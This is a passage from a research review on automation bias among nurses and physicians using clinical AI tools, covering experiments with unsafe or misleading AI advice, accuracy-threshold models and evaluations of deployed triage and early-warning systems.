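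Physicians who would have stopped the AI may still have moved towards its dose. Their average weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, and the same weight produces a larger change when the advice is more extreme. Suppose a physician plans to give 0.2 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute and moves a tenth of the way towards the AI's figure. The new dose is 0.21 if the AI recommends 0.3, and 0.28 if it recommends 1.0. In the experiment, noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.01 after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice, but fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

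The researchers acknowledge that such extreme doses may have made physicians look better at stopping unsafe advice than they normally are. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, where an expert panel had rated the treatments, poor recommendations increased agreement about as much as good ones did. It is reasonable to guess that the size of the error explains the difference, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it. An intensive care nurse who works with noradrenaline every week would probably notice a wildly abnormal dose too. But many of the errors that ward nurses meet are harder to spot, such as a sepsis risk of 8% for a patient who is deteriorating, because the number itself looks ordinary.

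Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for 19 of the physicians. They fixed their gaze on the AI's advice 37% more often when it was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanations or go back more often to the chart, the monitor or the patient. The researchers therefore question whether explanations protect people against unsafe advice. But these physicians had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they could recognise an extreme recommendation by comparing it with their own. A nurse who sees an alert before assessing the patient has no judgement of their own to compare it with, and would have to assess the patient to check it.

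In one of the two unsafe cases each physician saw, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's decision about whether to stop the AI. Only two of the 38 physicians (5%), both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe doses to accepting them. With so few physicians, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%. The abstract describes this as persuading physicians to change their dose, but the nurse was challenging their decision about whether to stop the AI.

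Most of the physicians had already decided to stop the unsafe doses, so the nurse was arguing for the AI's advice. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a nurse objects to bad advice that a physician wants to follow, which matters more for patients.

### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested errors that were much harder to spot. They randomly assigned 111 medical students, who had not yet begun their main clinical placements, to three groups of 37. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group had no help, one saw correct AI-generated explanations, and one saw misleading explanations, which often argued from true premises to a wrong conclusion. Most of the figures below come from *Study*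 (Solan, 2026), a news report on the trial. The third row is calculated from the first two.

| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Share of wrong answers that were the option the misleading explanation promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Share of all answers that were this option | 20% | 23% | 64% |
| Average confidence on a three-point scale | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

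Misleading explanations lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points and raised the share of answers that matched the promoted wrong option by 44 points. Accuracy fell by less because most of the students who chose that option due to the explanation would have been wrong anyway.

Without help, the students did about as well as someone guessing among five options, so the trial shows how a confident explanation affects people who know very little about the question. A nurse judging a familiar kind of patient has more knowledge to check the explanation against. Even among these students, the effect varied by question. On questions where the misleading explanations were most persuasive, 82% of students who received one chose the promoted answer, compared with 18% of the control group. On questions where they were less persuasive, the figures were 42% and 23%.

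Students often followed misleading explanations but gained almost nothing from correct ones. This is odd, because if they were simply deferring to the AI, correct explanations should have raised their scores a great deal. Perhaps the misleading explanations pointed more clearly to one option. If so, the trial partly compared direct advice with indirect advice, and its finding that harm outweighs benefit may not apply to tools that state right and wrong answers equally plainly.

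The effect on confidence may matter more for nurses. Correct and misleading explanations both raised confidence by about half a point. Students given correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but those given misleading explanations were about equally confident in both. On a ward, doubt often makes a nurse ask a colleague to look at a patient, and an explanation that removes the doubt could prevent that. The students in the trial had nobody to ask. In the editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) note that the test setting was artificial and suggest that the lack of supervision may have contributed to the result.

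Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the recommendation itself. They gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 prescribing questions each. Everyone saw recommendations from GPT-4o, a language model that has since been superseded and that was right 73% of the time, but only half of the students saw its reasoning. The reasoning raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the recommendation was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong:

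Overall effect = (0.73 × 6.3) − (0.27 × 4.9) = 3.3 percentage points

Overall, explanations helped these students but also made them more likely to follow the AI's mistakes. Khanna and colleagues argue that language models write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, and that readers mistake fluency for a sign of accuracy. Showing probabilities did not make the students more cautious. When the AI presented its two best options with a percentage for each, explanations of wrong advice lowered the students' performance by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points when it named a single option.

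Students who knew more than average but were suitably unsure of their answers lost the most from explanations of wrong advice, at 12.4 points. They had more correct answers to lose, and their uncertainty may have made them easier to persuade. An experienced nurse who suspects that a patient is deteriorating but is unsure whether to call could be in a similar position.

In the Ohio State experiment, highlighting patient data beside a prediction made no significant difference. Written reasoning may be more persuasive because it interprets the data for the reader, though the tasks were also different. Of the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies explanations made wrong advice more damaging, while in two others they lowered clinicians' trust in it.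 Hospitals therefore cannot assume that adding explanations to a nursing tool will help nurses catch its errors.

### How much experience protects people

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the mammogram experiment described earlier, compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. A later review that relies on it, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, reports that radiologists were right roughly 80% of the time when the suggested category was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

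Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. Correct suggestions may have raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have achieved alone, so the drop from 80% may overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Nine readers are too few to settle the question, but the comparison is fairer than the one in the mammogram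 experiment, which didn't measure how readers performed without AI.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a much larger experiment, published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin disease with an AI system. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady when the system gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students given the same task deferred more to wrong advice. But physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view, especially when it came with a written explanation. Experience may therefore protect people less on a ward where they see the alert before making their own assessment.

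According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the participants who performed worst without the AI deferred to it most. This agrees with the wound experiment, where nurses and physicians who did better on the photographs they assessed without AI accepted fewer wrong recommendations. Skill at the particular task seems to protect people, and it may have little to do with their years in the job. A nurse with 20 years on a surgical ward may be an expert at recognising sepsis after an operation but close to a beginner at grading a diabetic foot ulcer.

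Experts' advantage is less consistent across the wider literature. Ten studies in Jackson and colleagues' review examined whether experts act on AI advice differently from other clinicians. Five found that experts followed it less often, and five found no clear relationship. Two studies found specifically that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. Clinicians who follow all kinds of advice less often will also miss some good advice. In six of the 17 studies that compared performance, AI helped non-experts more than experts. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that errors planted in a chatbot's suggestions lowered the diagnostic scores even of physicians who had completed a course on AI.

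### When no alert appears

In the 2017 prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, 120 medical students entered prescriptions for nine invented patients. Each patient's list contained one prescribing error, and six of the nine errors were serious or potentially lethal. The prescribing system checked nothing for three patients and warned about the error for another three. For the remaining three, it missed the error and warned about a safe medicine instead.

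| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students missed the prescribing error | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Students left out the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

When the alerts were wrong, students made more omission errors (missing a prescribing error that the system failed to flag) than commission errors (leaving out a safe medicine because of a false alert). But false alerts raised the error rate about twice as much as missing alerts did, by 56.9 percentage points compared with 28.7. This is because students without any alerts already missed almost half of the prescribing errors but seldom left out a safe medicine. Leaving out a safe medicine will often harm a patient less than giving a dangerous one, though.

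The experiment cannot isolate the effect of a missing alert, because the system always gave a false alert for the same patient. A student who had dealt with that alert may have stopped looking, assuming that the system had found the problem. When an early warning tool misses a deteriorating patient, the nurse may receive no other message that could be a distraction. The missing alert could then affect nurses less than it affected the students, or more if nurses take the lack of any message as reassurance.

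A later mammography study, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, also measured where readers looked. When the AI had missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%, and readers spent less time looking at those cases. In the Imperial College simulation, by contrast, physicians looked more at the AI screen when the AI recommended an unsafe dose. A strange recommendation can make clinicians suspicious, but they get no warning when the AI misses something.

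These results are probably more relevant to ward nursing than the dosing results. A nurse looking after several patients has to decide whom to see first, and an alert for one patient may take attention away from another whose deterioration the tool has missed. Nurses cannot catch this error by scrutinising the tool's advice, because it has given none about the second patient. They have to keep checking the patients without alerts.

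### Why the results may not transfer to nurses

Other professions have the same difficulty. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for sonographers, states that nobody has yet tested them with deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning. Its warnings about automation bias therefore rest on experiments in mammography, chest radiography and pathology.

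Few experiments have tested nurses and physicians on the same cases, and their results conflict, so profession alone is a poor guide to who will be misled. In the wound experiment, nurses and physicians accepted wrong advice almost equally often. In the treatment experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong predictions seemed to mislead nurse practitioners and physician assistants more than physicians.

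Training affects which errors a person can recognise. Medical students prepare to diagnose disease and choose drugs, while registered nurses learn to assess patients and respond to changes in their condition. The students who guessed at exam questions may resemble a nurse faced with an unfamiliar diagnosis, but they are a poor model for a nurse deciding whether a patient looks worse than an hour ago.

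Nurses also have less authority to override a wrong recommendation. A physician in the Imperial College simulation could reject the AI's dose and prescribe another. A registered nurse who distrusts a dose can question it or decline to give it, but usually needs a prescriber to change the order. Nurses therefore rely more on asking for help to guard against wrong advice. So did the junior physicians in the simulation, who wanted a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians. But physicians in the simulation could ask for help without having to wake a colleague or risk appearing incompetent.

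Workload also differed. The Imperial College physicians saw one patient at a time and were allowed about seven minutes for each, without time pressure. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which time limits lowered clinicians' accuracy without AI, but clinicians who had AI relied on it and did as well as those who were not rushed. The same reliance would presumably do more harm when the tool is wrong. Interruptions made no difference in the prescribing experiment, but the half-finished prescription was still on the screen when the students returned. A nurse called away while assessing a patient may have no such reminder.

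The type of decision may matter most. Intensive care physicians usually set a blood pressure target, and the bedside nurse adjusts the noradrenaline to reach it. The simulation therefore gave physicians a decision that nurses often make, and intensive care nurses might recognise an unsafe dose at least as well as the physicians did. They would also see how the patient's blood pressure responded and could adjust the dose again. A ward nurse who decides not to call a physician because the tool shows a low risk may get no such feedback until the patient is much sicker.

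## Models of how accurate a tool must be

A hospital choosing a tool may know how accurate the tool is, but not how often its nurses will be wrong when they use it. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate nurses' error rate from the tool's accuracy. The simulation had no nurse participants and instead combines published data on how often people follow AI advice with assumptions about experience and task complexity.

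### Tajima's simulation

The main formula counts an error whenever the tool is wrong and the nurse follows it:

Error = reliance × (1 − A)

A is the tool's accuracy, from 0 to 1, and reliance is the probability that the nurse follows its advice. Reliance depends on A, on the nurse's experience E (years divided by ten) and on the complexity of the task C, which is 0 for low, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for high:

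Reliance = 0.471 + 0.201A − 0.20E + 0.20C + 0.10AE + 0.10AC

Take a nurse with no experience who faces a highly complex task with a tool that is right 70% of the time. E is 0, so two of the terms disappear:

Reliance = 0.471 + (0.201 × 0.7) + 0.20 + (0.10 × 0.7) = 0.88

Error = 0.88 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.26

The nurse would be wrong about one time in four. If the nurse had ten years' experience, reliance would fall to 0.75 and the error rate to 0.23.

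Tajima also calculated how accurate the tool must be to meet a target error rate. For the inexperienced nurse on complex tasks, the tool must be right at least 89% of the time to keep errors under 10%, and 78% of the time to keep them under 20%. For a nurse with ten years' experience on simple tasks, the figures are 81% and 54%.

The target mostly determines the 89% threshold. To meet the target, a nurse who followed every recommendation would need a tool that was right 90% of the time, and the simulated novice follows nearly every one. This is also why the threshold stayed between 88% and 90% when Tajima recalculated it from different combinations of the reliance data.

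The main formula assumes that nurses are always right when they reject advice. A nurse who rejected all of a tool's advice would then never make a mistake, so the tool could only do harm. The formula therefore cannot show whether a tool is worth having.

### When the nurse can also be wrong

Tajima also analysed a joint model, which includes the nurse's own accuracy, p. With R for reliance:

Joint error = R(1 − A) + (1 − R)(1 − p)

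The first part covers decisions in which the nurse follows the tool and the tool is wrong. The second covers decisions in which the nurse overrides the tool and is wrong. Without the tool, the error rate would be 1 − p. Subtracting this from the joint error gives the change that the tool makes:

R(1 − A) + (1 − R)(1 − p) − (1 − p) = R(1 − A) − R(1 − p) = R(p − A)

The tool reduces errors only if this result is negative, which requires A to be greater than p. Reliance affects the size of the change but not its direction. Suppose again that the tool is right 70% of the time and reliance is 0.88. A nurse who is right 60% of the time alone would be wrong less often with the tool (31% of the time instead of 40%), but one who is right 80% of the time alone would be wrong more often (29% instead of 20%).

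A tool can therefore meet an error target and still do harm. If a novice nurse is right 95% of the time on a complex task and the tool is right 90% of the time, their joint error rate is 9.7%. That is under the 10% target but nearly double the nurse's unaided error rate of 5%.

A good tool can also miss the target if nurses don't follow it often enough. In the simulation, nurses with ten years' experience follow a perfect tool only 57% of the time on simple tasks. If these nurses are right 60% of the time on their own, their error rate with a perfect tool is still (1 − 0.57) × (1 − 0.6), or about 17%.

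### When nurses can partly tell good advice from bad

The joint model assumes that nurses follow right and wrong advice equally often. Their accuracy with the tool is then an average of A and p, so nurse and tool together can never be more accurate than the better of the two alone. Real nurses may do better, since participants in the vignette experiment by Choudhury and colleagues accepted 83.5% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones.

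The table applies those rates to a hypothetical nurse who is right 75% of the time, both without the tool and when rejecting its advice.

| Per 100 decisions | Tool right 70% of the time | Tool right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 58 | 75 |
| Accepts wrong advice | 15 | 5 |
| Rejects advice and decides alone | 27 | 20 |
| Correct when deciding alone | 20 | 15 |
| Total correct | 78 | 90 |

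The less accurate tool now helps, raising the nurse from 75 correct decisions to 78, even though it is right less often than she is. What matters is how often the advice she accepts is right:

Share of accepted advice that is right = 0.835A ÷ [0.835A + 0.50(1 − A)]

The tool helps if this share is greater than p. The share is 80% for the first tool and 94% for the second, so the first tool would help any nurse who is right less than 80% of the time without it.

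This depends on how well nurses decide after rejecting advice. If the only choice is whether to call a physician, a nurse who rejects the advice is right only when the advice is wrong, and always right then. The totals then become 73 and 80, and the first tool makes the nurse's decisions slightly worse. Even with several possible answers, people who override an accurate tool are often wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians who rejected the tool's diagnosis were right in only 33 of 104 cases. Across all 1,300 assessments, though, clinicians changed 384 diagnoses from wrong to right after seeing the AI's advice and 46 from right to wrong.

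The acceptance rates would also change with the tool's accuracy. Participants in the vignette experiment could see from the feedback that their tool was often wrong. Nurses with a tool that is right 90% of the time would probably accept more of its advice, both right and wrong. If the hypothetical nurse accepted 95% of the tool's right advice and 75% of its wrong advice, she would make 91 correct decisions instead of 90, but she would be much more likely to follow the tool when it was wrong.

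### Speed dating and assumed coefficients

Tajima estimated only two of the six numbers in the reliance formula, 0.471 and 0.201, from data. Both come from three experiments in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), which recruited 3,502 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again, and could revise their answer after seeing a computer model's prediction. Yin and colleagues chose this task partly because it needs no expertise. Tajima gives these participants an experience score of 0, the same as a nurse with no experience. Yin and colleagues warn that people might respond differently when the stakes are high, as when doctors make life-or-death decisions.

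In the largest experiment, Yin and colleagues showed every participant the same predictions but told different groups that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate. Agreement rose from about 75% at the lowest claim to 82% at the highest. This shows how people respond to a claim about accuracy, but a nurse may have to judge a tool from her own experience of it. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) let participants see that a model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time so far. By Tajima's reanalysis, participants then agreed with it 64% and 66% of the time, respectively.

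These figures also overstate reliance, because they include agreement that the model did not cause.

The estimated effect of accuracy is doubtful too. Taken separately, the three experiments give values of 0.023, 0.037 and 0.158, all lower than the 0.201 that Tajima uses, so 0.201 cannot be an average of them. This is probably because the participants in Lu and Yin's experiment agreed least and also saw the least accurate model, so combining the experiments attributes some of the differences between them to accuracy. The doubt matters little for the 89% threshold, which depends mainly on reliance being high.

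Tajima assumed values for the other four coefficients, none larger than the estimated effect of accuracy. When Tajima let all four vary widely and even change sign, the median threshold for keeping a novice's errors under 10% on complex tasks fell from 0.89 to 0.84. Tajima advises readers to rely on the order of the thresholds more than on their exact values, but the assumed coefficients largely determine that order. Because Tajima assumed that novices rely on tools more than experienced nurses do, the simulation cannot provide evidence that novices need more accurate tools.

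The vignette experiment allows a rough check of both formulas. Its tool was right 47.6% of the time, and for moderately complex cases Tajima's formula predicts reliance between 54% for people with ten years' experience and 69% for those with none. Participants accepted 66% of recommendations, which fits reasonably well. At that level of reliance, the error formula predicts that participants would accept wrong advice in 35% of all decisions, but they did so in only 26%. The error formula's prediction is too high because participants could partly tell right advice from wrong.

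### How accurate language models are in 2026

Tajima put the accuracy of general-purpose language models on complex clinical tasks at about 50% to 70%, citing two papers from 2024, one of them a test of GPT-4. Current models are much better at diagnosis. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 cases written by clinicians. Each model had to question a simulated patient, order tests and record a diagnosis. Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 87.4%. Tajima's main formula predicts that a novice using a tool that is 90.7% accurate would be wrong on 9% of complex tasks, just within the strict target.

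The highest score for completing the whole assessment was only 29.4%, achieved by Claude Opus 5. To pass a case, a model also had to ask every essential question and take every required action. Claude Opus 5 asked about 90% of the essential questions but took all the required actions in only 44% of cases. The right value of A therefore depends on what the nurse uses the tool for. It might be about 0.9 if she wants a likely diagnosis, but far lower if she relies on the tool to identify everything that needs checking.

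Exam scores are higher still. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.9% of questions correctly. In *Performance of Large Language Models for Oncology Nursing Decision Support* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026), five chatbots tested in late 2025 scored between 77% and 93% on questions from a Chinese nursing exam. These scores may overstate how well the models would perform on a ward. *From knowledge to judgment*, a study of the Chinese nurse licensing exam, found that 27% of the best models' errors involved setting priorities, which is a large part of a ward nurse's job.

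Results for triage vary more. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, gave six models written descriptions of 50 patients with urological problems. The models chose correctly between emergency care, a routine appointment and staying at home 89.1% of the time, but 3.1% of their responses contained a dangerous error. Accuracy was lower with real patients and five urgency levels. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, compared the decisions of models from 2025 with those of physicians for 39,375 emergency patients, and the best model agreed with the physicians 61.7% of the time.

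Language models do worse when they must follow a conversation, as a triage nurse does. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, scored agreement with the reference urgency level on a scale where 1 is perfect. With a completed record, the best model scored 0.70. When models read simulated nurse–patient conversations and chose when to decide, the best scored 0.295, while three expert clinicians scored 0.89 or higher. The models based their answers largely on the patient's first complaint and made poor use of later information. Srirag and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, so newer models may do better. The large gap between the models and the clinicians suggests that A was well below p, although these scores are not percentages of correct answers. If A was below p, the joint model predicts that the tool would do harm.

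On other tasks, clinicians' accuracy is low enough for a moderately good tool to exceed it. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) cites an international assessment in which triage accuracy was only about 44% to 50% in some settings. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus scored 86.6 out of 100 on the initial treatment of primary care cases, Gemini scored 62.9 and physicians scored 61.2. To use the joint model, a hospital would need to measure the accuracy of its nurses and its tool on the same patients, because p varies at least as much as A.

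### Accuracy when emergencies are rare

A single accuracy figure is particularly misleading for tools that monitor patients for deterioration. Emergencies were so rare on the wards Romero-Brufau and colleagues studied that a tool that never raised an alarm would have been right in 99.5% of patient-shifts. It would have missed every emergency but still passed all of Tajima's thresholds.

For these tools, a hospital would have to compare A and p separately for deteriorating and stable patients. Suppose nurses alone recognise 80% of deteriorating patients and the tool recognises 60%. If nurses follow the tool half the time, the joint model predicts they will recognise only 70%, even if the tool is more accurate than they are across the whole ward.

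## What is seen where tools are already in use

Studies of tools in daily use mostly measure deaths, waiting times and minutes of work, and rarely how often nurses are right with and without the tool. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, found ten controlled evaluations of machine-learning tools in nursing. In eight of them, a nurse received the tool's output and had to act on it. Such studies can show whether patients did better, which vignette studies cannot. It is much harder to find out what nurses did when the tool was wrong, and Kosmidis and colleagues ask future studies to report overrides and error cases.

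### Triage levels before and after an AI tool

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, by Taylor and colleagues, covers three emergency departments in one US health system for 180 days before and 180 days after each introduced an AI triage tool. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), summarises the results and adds an economic analysis.

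The tool uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, known medical problems and means of arrival to estimate three risks: death or intensive care, emergency surgery, and hospital admission. It converts these risks into a recommended triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 and shows the nurse the reasons in plain language. The nurse may choose a different level. If the 74-year-old woman with pneumonia got a 4, she might go to a fast-track area meant for patients who do not need a bed.

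The first row of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Triage level assigned | Before (83,404 visits) | After (91,244 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2, most urgent | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4–5, least urgent | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |

The number of urgent patients hardly changed, while the number in the two lowest levels rose by more than 12,000. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences.

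Shorter stays are good for patients as long as those in the fast-track area belong there. Some of the extra 12,000 may have been sicker than their triage level implied, and Levin and colleagues do not report how often nurses followed a recommendation that was too low. Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?*, a news report on the study, is somewhat reassuring because it describes nurses with the tool as more attentive to patients who needed admission, surgery or intensive care.

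A before-and-after comparison can also reflect changes unrelated to the tool. The departments introduced it on different dates between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was changing who came to hospital. The staggered dates make this less of a problem, because a single outside event is unlikely to have coincided with all three introductions.

Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses who agreed with the tool often with nurses who agreed less often. This comparison is weak evidence of the tool's influence, because skilled nurses will often agree with a good tool even if they ignore it. For example, suppose the choice is between two levels, and the tool is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the nurses' own. A nurse who is right 90% of the time alone would match the tool in 74% of cases without seeing its recommendations, and a nurse who is right 60% of the time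 would match it in 56%. Any difference in their patients' care could come entirely from the difference in skill.

Hospitals have a financial reason to want nurses to follow a tool that speeds up care. Levin and colleagues estimate that the three departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most costs stay fixed as patient numbers grow, or by $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. Levin works for the company Danaher Diagnostics.

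### An early warning system built on nurses' records

Most early warning scores use the patient's measurements, but CONCERN uses the way nurses document their care. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) lists inputs that include how often nurses record vital signs and comment on them, the notes they write, the as-needed medicines they give and the medicines they withhold. A nurse who is uneasy about the woman with pneumonia might measure her breathing rate at two in the morning, when no check is due, and add a comment. Both actions would tend to raise the patient's score.

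Nurses, physicians and other prescribers see the result as a green, yellow or red icon on their patient list. No alarm interrupts them. The developers set the thresholds so that 2% to 3% of patients would be red and 20% to 25% yellow, or about one red patient and six or seven yellow ones on a ward of 30.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 74 units in four US hospitals either to display the system's score or to continue with usual care. Each health system ran the trial for a year between October 2020 and October 2022.

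| | CONCERN displayed | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 |
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) |
| Average length of stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower with CONCERN (95% interval 22% to 47%). NEJM Journal Watch reports this as one fewer death for every 250 patients. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not clearly differ.

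Units were randomly assigned to display the score, so this is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after study. The usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group had nine, but the researchers accounted for this difference in their analysis. Patients also moved between units, so the researchers attributed each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift.

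The way the trial counted deaths could also favour CONCERN. It counted only deaths that were the patient's first serious event, so it may have left out people who died after an unplanned transfer to intensive care, and these transfers were more common with CONCERN. A rough calculation suggests that this cannot explain the whole result. At the usual-care death rate, about 314 patients in the CONCERN group would have died, 133 more than the trial counted. The group had about 58 more transfers than expected at the usual-care rate, and even if all 58 of those patients had died uncounted, they would account for less than half of the gap.

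CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* interprets the extra transfers as timely escalation. The fall in deaths fits that interpretation, but some of the transfers may have been unnecessary, and the trial did not distinguish these from the necessary ones.

The study also did not analyse wrong scores separately. A misleading green icon could be unusually hard to correct, because a reassured nurse may check the patient less often and write fewer comments, which gives the system fewer signs of concern to use in the next score. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti said the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. Its accuracy therefore depends on nurses continuing to act on their own worries whatever colour the icon is. The lower death rate suggests that most of them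 did, or that the benefits of correct scores outweighed the harm from wrong ones.

Physicians may also account for much of the result. Nurses already know which patients worry them, and CONCERN makes that worry visible to people who can order treatment. A tool that flags something nurses did not already suspect could affect their decisions quite differently.

### Mixed results from other alerts

Other tools that nurses use have had less consistent results. The following figures come from the review by Kosmidis and colleagues.

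| Tool and setting | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert phoned to the charge nurse, two US intensive care units | 142 patients randomly assigned to the new alert or an older one | Deaths 12.4 percentage points lower |
| Septic shock alert, four US children's emergency departments | 1,331 visits, with the alert visible or hidden | Early treatment in 39.0% with the alert visible and 38.9% with it hidden |
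| COMPOSER sepsis alert, two US emergency departments | 6,217 patients, compared with the trend expected without it | Deaths 1.9 percentage points lower |
| CHARTwatch deterioration alert, Canadian medical wards | 13,649 admissions, with other wards for comparison | Deaths 21% lower, but anything from 50% lower to 24% higher is plausible |
| Fall-risk tool, 12 South Korean wards | 42,476 admissions | Fewer falls at first, but no lasting trend and no fewer injuries |

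A tool can fail to improve outcomes even when its advice is good. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of tools in digital hospitals, describes a US trial published in 2013 with 19,116 patients. The tool's alerts were highly specific for patients who later died or went to intensive care, but sending the alerts to the nurse manager in real time changed neither outcome. Good predictions may reach someone who cannot act or who has already done everything possible.

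A favourable average can likewise hide longer waits for some patients. One study that Kosmidis and colleagues reviewed covered 396,466 messages from patients to clinics. Nurses had read messages in order of arrival until software began moving those it flagged as urgent to the front. Nurses then opened the flagged messages a median of 9 minutes sooner during business hours and 21 minutes sooner at other times. But if the software misses an urgent message, flagged messages will move ahead of it, and the nurse may read it later than she would have before. She cannot override the mistake until she has seen the message.

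Patients just below an alert threshold may lose out in a similar way. In another of the ten studies, an alert on four US medical wards led the nurse and physician to discuss the patient. The researchers compared patients whose scores were just above the threshold with patients just below it, who had almost the same predicted risk but no alert to prompt a discussion. Those just above it were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need more intensive care later.

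### A wound app on hospital wards

The Munich pilot in *Effects of a transformer-based AI-based application to support incontinence-associated dermatitis* came closer to measuring nurses' decisions. Observers watched 88 nurses treat pressure injuries or skin damage from incontinence on seven wards. The first 45 used the hospital's normal documentation. The other 43 photographed the wound with an app, which suggested its type and severity and then advised on care. A member of the research team assessed each wound independently.

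| | Normal documentation | With the app |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for care and documentation | 9.2 minutes | 12.8 minutes |
| Correct wound type | 91% | 88% |
| Correct severity, when the type was right | 32% | 66% |
| Pressed reddened skin to test it, or had no need to | 62% | 88% |

Nurses were slower with the app, although the researchers had expected it to save time. The researchers suggest this was because the nurses had little practice with it and may have documented more. Nurses in both groups rated their task load about the same.

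Surprisingly, nurses improved most at grading severity, where correct answers doubled, even though this was the AI's least reliable task. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.86 for wound type but only 0.55 for the severity of pressure injuries and 0.29 for the severity of incontinence damage. The researchers think the app's written guidance on grading may have helped. The app also hid severity predictions when its confidence was below 60%, which may have kept nurses from seeing some of the worst ones. Nurses may have done more skin tests simply because the app prompted them to enter the result.

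Nurses using the app got the type or severity wrong in 18 of 43 cases, compared with 32 of 45 without it. The published results do not include how many of those 18 errors the nurses copied from the app. The researchers could probably count them, since they had the AI's predictions, the nurses' answers and a reference assessment, but a rate estimated from so few cases would be imprecise.

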